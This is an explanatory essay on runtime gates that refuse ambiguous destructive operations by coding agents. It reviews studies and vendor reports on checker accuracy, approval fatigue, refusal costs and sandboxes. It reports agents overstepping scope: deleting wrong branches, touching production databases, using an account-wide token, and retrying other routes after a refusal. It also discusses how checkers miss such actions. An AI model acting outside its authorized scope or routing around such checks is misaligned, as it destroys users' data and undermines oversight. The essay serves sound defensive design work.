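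Other rules apply whether or not the operation is ambiguous. According to OpenAI, Codex always requires approval when a tool is labeled destructive. One rule in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) flags every permanent deletion, even of folders that the next build would recreate.

| Rule | The call runs if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Edit tools in Claude Code and Mistral Vibe | The old text occurs exactly once | Fixed code |
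| *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* | The record and its state match the request and the impact check | Fixed code |
| Read-first gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* | The agent has read the record | Fixed code |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user authorized this action on this target | A model |
| Codex's Auto-review | The action is authorized or its risk is acceptable | A model |
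| Codex's rule for destructive labels | Somebody approves it | The user or the reviewing model |

The case for refusing ambiguous operations rests on four premises:

1. Agents sometimes mistake the target.
2. Software can detect enough of these cases.
3. Refusals cost less than the losses they prevent.
4. Agents respond to a refusal by clarifying.

### How often agents mistake the target

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 routine tasks, such as deleting old branches, in 32 wordings each. The environment and the right action were the same for every wording of a task, and the agents worked without an approval step. When the wording named the exact target, agents affected a wrong object in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", they did so in 75.1% of such runs.

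Agents acted almost as often when the operation affected a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it affected a contained one (65.5%). This supports putting the check in the runtime rather than relying on the model to be more careful when an operation could do more damage.

One objection is that these requests were vague by design and the models mostly small. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5, on 128 similar tasks. When the request named the target, at most 3% of requests led to an action outside the permitted scope. For the broadest requests, the share was 31% to 75%, depending on the product. Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the permitted environment, the owner and usually the software component.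 With this addition, no agent attempted an action outside the scope in 384 repeated runs.

So better requests would prevent most of these mistakes. But users often can't foresee which detail the agent will lack, and a refusal alerts them to it just before it matters. The mistakes also occur outside benchmarks. Anthropic's internal log includes one agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and another that attempted changes to a production database. None of these sources measures how often such mistakes happen in ordinary work.

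### Whether software can detect the ambiguity

Fixed rules range from very accurate to nearly useless. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the gate for cancellations blocked 161 calls, all of them correctly. A gate for baggage changes blocked 42 calls, only two of which were wrong. The read-first gate was right in 70 of 90 cases. Each rule therefore needs its own audit, and the method only works where current data is enough to determine whether a call should be blocked.

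The vendors report good results for their model-based checkers. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of this kind (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

Yang and colleagues got much worse results from the checkers in three products. They submitted the same recorded actions twice, once with the original request and once with the added sentence about scope.

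| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original → with scope | Authorized actions blocked, original → with scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

With the original requests, the checkers did not block out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. The main reason is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a restriction that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output. For example, one request was to remove old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark permitted removing only the user's own files, but the request did not mention owners. Stronger models did not consistently do better, and reasoning could not have recovered the unstated restrictions.

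This is strong evidence against having a checker guess what the user would permit. It is weaker evidence against refusing ambiguous operations, because that only requires detecting that the matching files belong to several people and that the request doesn't say whose to delete. Such a rule would also have to block deletion of the user's own files, since the request doesn't settle that case either. That block is a false alarm if each call is counted separately, but one answer from the user can settle the whole request, and the right-hand figures in the table show how much an answer can help.

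Those figures are a best case because Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the benchmark's own answers, which were complete and correct. Real users will leave things out. People also disagree about what is ambiguous. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), annotators judged whether changes to simulated office data were authorized, and chose "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. Human judgments on whether a task needed clarification matched the benchmark's in 50 of 61 cases.

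A checker also needs facts that the command may not contain. For example, a command that cancels a job by its number doesn't show whose job it is. In a test with nine models, checkers that knew the permitted scope missed 60% of wrong cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them. Claude Code deliberately withholds tool outputs from its classifier because they may contain planted instructions. A runtime could avoid this conflict by using fixed code to look up the job's owner and passing only that field to the checker. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code now does something similar for Git, giving the classifier the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

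### What a refusal costs

Suppose that 1 in 2,000 destructive calls is wrong, and that a rule catches 90% of wrong calls but also stops 10% of sound ones. These figures are invented. Out of 2,000 calls, the rule catches 0.9 wrong ones on average and stops 199.9 of the 1,999 sound ones, which makes about 222 sound calls per catch. If each refusal costs $2, perhaps a minute or two of a developer's time, a catch costs about $444. In general:

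```text
cost per catch = c × f × (1 − p) / (d × p)

p = share of destructive calls that are wrong    (1/2,000)
d = share of wrong calls that the rule catches   (0.9)
f = share of sound calls that the rule stops     (0.1)
c = cost of one refusal                          ($2)
```

The rule is worthwhile if the average loss it prevents is larger than that. This depends heavily on whether somebody can restore the data:

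| What the wrong call deletes | Average loss | Worth $444? |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled files that the next build recreates | $3 | No |
| Records that a reliable backup restores in two hours | $200 | No |
| The same records, if the backup fails 5% of the time and a permanent loss costs $50,000 | 0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,690 | Yes |
| Records with no other copy | $50,000 | Yes |

With these numbers, the answer changes if the backup fails more than about once in 200 attempts. A team that has never tested its backups can't know whether they are that reliable. Restoring data can also take much longer than two hours, and in Grigorev's case it took a day.

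The cost of catching a wrong call is just as sensitive to the other inputs. It is $44 if 1 in 200 calls is wrong and $4,444 if 1 in 20,000 is. With the error rates that Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Code's checker, it is about $5,000 for the original requests and $87 once the scope is explicit.

The cost of a refusal also depends on who resolves it. If the agent can resolve the ambiguity with a five-cent lookup, the 222 unnecessary refusals cost about $11, and even the two-hour restoration is worth preventing. A runtime can therefore be strict about facts the agent can look up, such as whether a database is in production, but it should refuse less readily when only a person can answer.

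For large batches, the runtime can also refuse only part of the work. *CONTRAMEM* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent had to delete a set of emails but keep one that the user had described vaguely. In successful runs, the agent deleted the emails that could not be the exception and then asked about the rest. In failed runs, it asked immediately and deleted nothing.

Codex's reviewer already takes the possible loss into account, though not always well. In the test by Yang and colleagues, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, and approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, its reasons included that the action was reversible, limited or small. The calculation above supports that reasoning for files that somebody can restore, but the reviewer has to identify those files correctly.

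### What agents do after a refusal

Trębacz and colleagues describe a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The reviewer examined 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three. Refusing ambiguous destructive operations depends on agents responding this way, but seven denials are very few, and they covered all kinds of risky action.

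In the airline experiment, which has more data, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked at least one call. The gates also seemed to help the newer GPT-5.2, which improved from 61.2% to 71.6% across all tasks. Even with the gates, GPT-4o-mini failed two thirds of its runs on those 26 tasks. On one task, it kept running into the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

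How often an agent asks the user a question depends partly on its runtime. In the study by Ji and colleagues, the model Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex runtime but 10.5% in OpenCode. They suspect that Codex made asking easier by offering a tool for it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs. No runtime refused an operation in these tests, so the results measure how readily agents ask on their own.

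A runtime that refuses calls should therefore offer such a tool and limit repeated attempts. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

A badly worded refusal can also do harm. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a server with two tools, one that required a `presentation` field and another that rejected the field and said to remove it. A small model composed a complete answer but sent `presentation` to the wrong tool, and it failed all five runs. An error that pointed to the other tool would have been more useful.

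The error message also must not reveal the value that would pass the check. If it reports that 1,480 rows match instead of the expected 212, the agent could enter 1,480 and try again. Evidence about one target should not count for another. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), an agent had deleted one unused email alias and moved on to the next, and the system stopped it because nobody had checked whether the second alias was still in use.

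### Approval fatigue

If every refusal goes to a person, people stop reading them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. To test how carefully people read them, the company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

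Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. But the decline during a session is hard to explain without fatigue. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious, and ambiguous ones are presumably harder to spot.

In the calculation above, a person would see about 222 unnecessary questions for each one that mattered. If people caught only 13.6% of the wrong calls that reached them, preventing one loss would take more than 1,600 unnecessary questions and cost about $3,300.

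Frequent interruptions also lead users to turn off protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues say they built Auto-review because users who tire of prompts switch to full access.

The runtime should return the refusal to the agent first, and involve a person only when neither the request nor a lookup resolves the ambiguity. The question should then require a choice between specific options, such as "Delete the files of Alex, Sam or both?" A user can approve a yes-or-no prompt without reading it, but has to read this one to answer it. Some evidence suggests that people look harder at more substantial questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission prompts, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

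A runtime cannot always reach a user to confirm a destructive operation. Yao and colleagues found MCP tools that request confirmation if the runtime can relay the request, and otherwise run anyway. Refusing to run without confirmation is safer. Claude Code ends the process after repeated refusals if it cannot reach the user, and *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) calls for irreversible operations to stay blocked when a check fails.

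### Mistakes that the rule cannot see

Much of the information needed to apply the rule isn't visible in a general-purpose shell. If an agent runs a Python script that works out which folders to delete, the command may contain only the script's name. Anthropic's classifier also evaluates the code the agent has written, and auto mode suspends user settings that would let any Python script run unchecked. But neither the command nor the code shows a value that the script reads from a file while it runs.

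A stricter runtime could allow shell deletions only in a few disposable folders and require all other deletions to go through a tool that lists the items first. This would also block many routine commands, and the operating system would still have to enforce the rule, because no runtime can recognize every script that deletes files.

Some destructive calls look unambiguous but name the wrong target. A checker can compare the agent's call with the user's request, but that doesn't help if the user named the wrong file. The preconditions that Liu and colleagues tested reject file names and IDs that the model has invented, but they accept a wrong name if it belongs to a real file.

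Agents may also try another route after a refusal, so the block has to protect the resource itself, not just one tool. The gate in Dhuri (2026), *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, worked this way and stopped every forbidden request that agents made.

### Sandboxes, permissions and undo

Other safeguards prevent losses that a refusal would miss, mostly because they don't depend on recognizing a mistake.

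| Safeguard | Loss it can prevent that refusal may miss | Loss it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A script deletes personal files outside the project | The agent deletes the wrong file inside the project |
| Narrower permissions | The agent gives the exact ID of a production database, but its token works only in staging | The agent deletes the wrong item among those it may delete |
| Backup | The user asks for the wrong deletion and everyone approves it | Changes since the last backup are gone |
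| Undo or delayed deletion | Somebody notices the mistake an hour later | Nobody notices until the period has ended |

A sandbox would have contained the Claude Code clean-up that reached a user's home folder, even if no checker understood the command. But sandboxes take work to maintain because each new capability needs its own settings, and five of the eleven agents in *Harness Engineering* had no built-in sandbox in July 2026. Codex had one of the most thorough sandboxes, which kept the folder with the project's Git history read-only even when the agent could edit everything around it. Git history was one of the most serious losses when the mirror script followed links into a live project.

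The sandbox also determines which actions Codex's reviewer checks. In OpenAI's sample, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside it and needed no review. If one of them had deleted the wrong project file, the reviewer could not have stopped it. Claude Code similarly lets its agent edit project files without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that users can review these edits through version control. That is reasonable for committed work, but not for uncommitted changes.

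Narrower permissions suit cases where someone knows the limits in advance. They would have been the best protection for PocketOS, where the agent found a token that gave access to the whole account. They are less useful for requests like "clean up my old branches", because an agent with permission to delete the right branches can usually delete the wrong ones too. In these cases, a runtime that refuses the ambiguous operation adds protection that the other preventive measures do not.

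Backups and undo are the only safeguards in the table that help after a wrong deletion has gone through. They also reduce the need for refusals, because the proposal doesn't count an easily reversed deletion as destructive, so the runtime can let it run. Adding a 48-hour delay to every deletion therefore leaves far fewer ambiguous calls to refuse. Most of those that remain are operations that a delay can't make reversible, such as overwriting a file that has no other copy, and for these even a very disruptive refusal may be justified.
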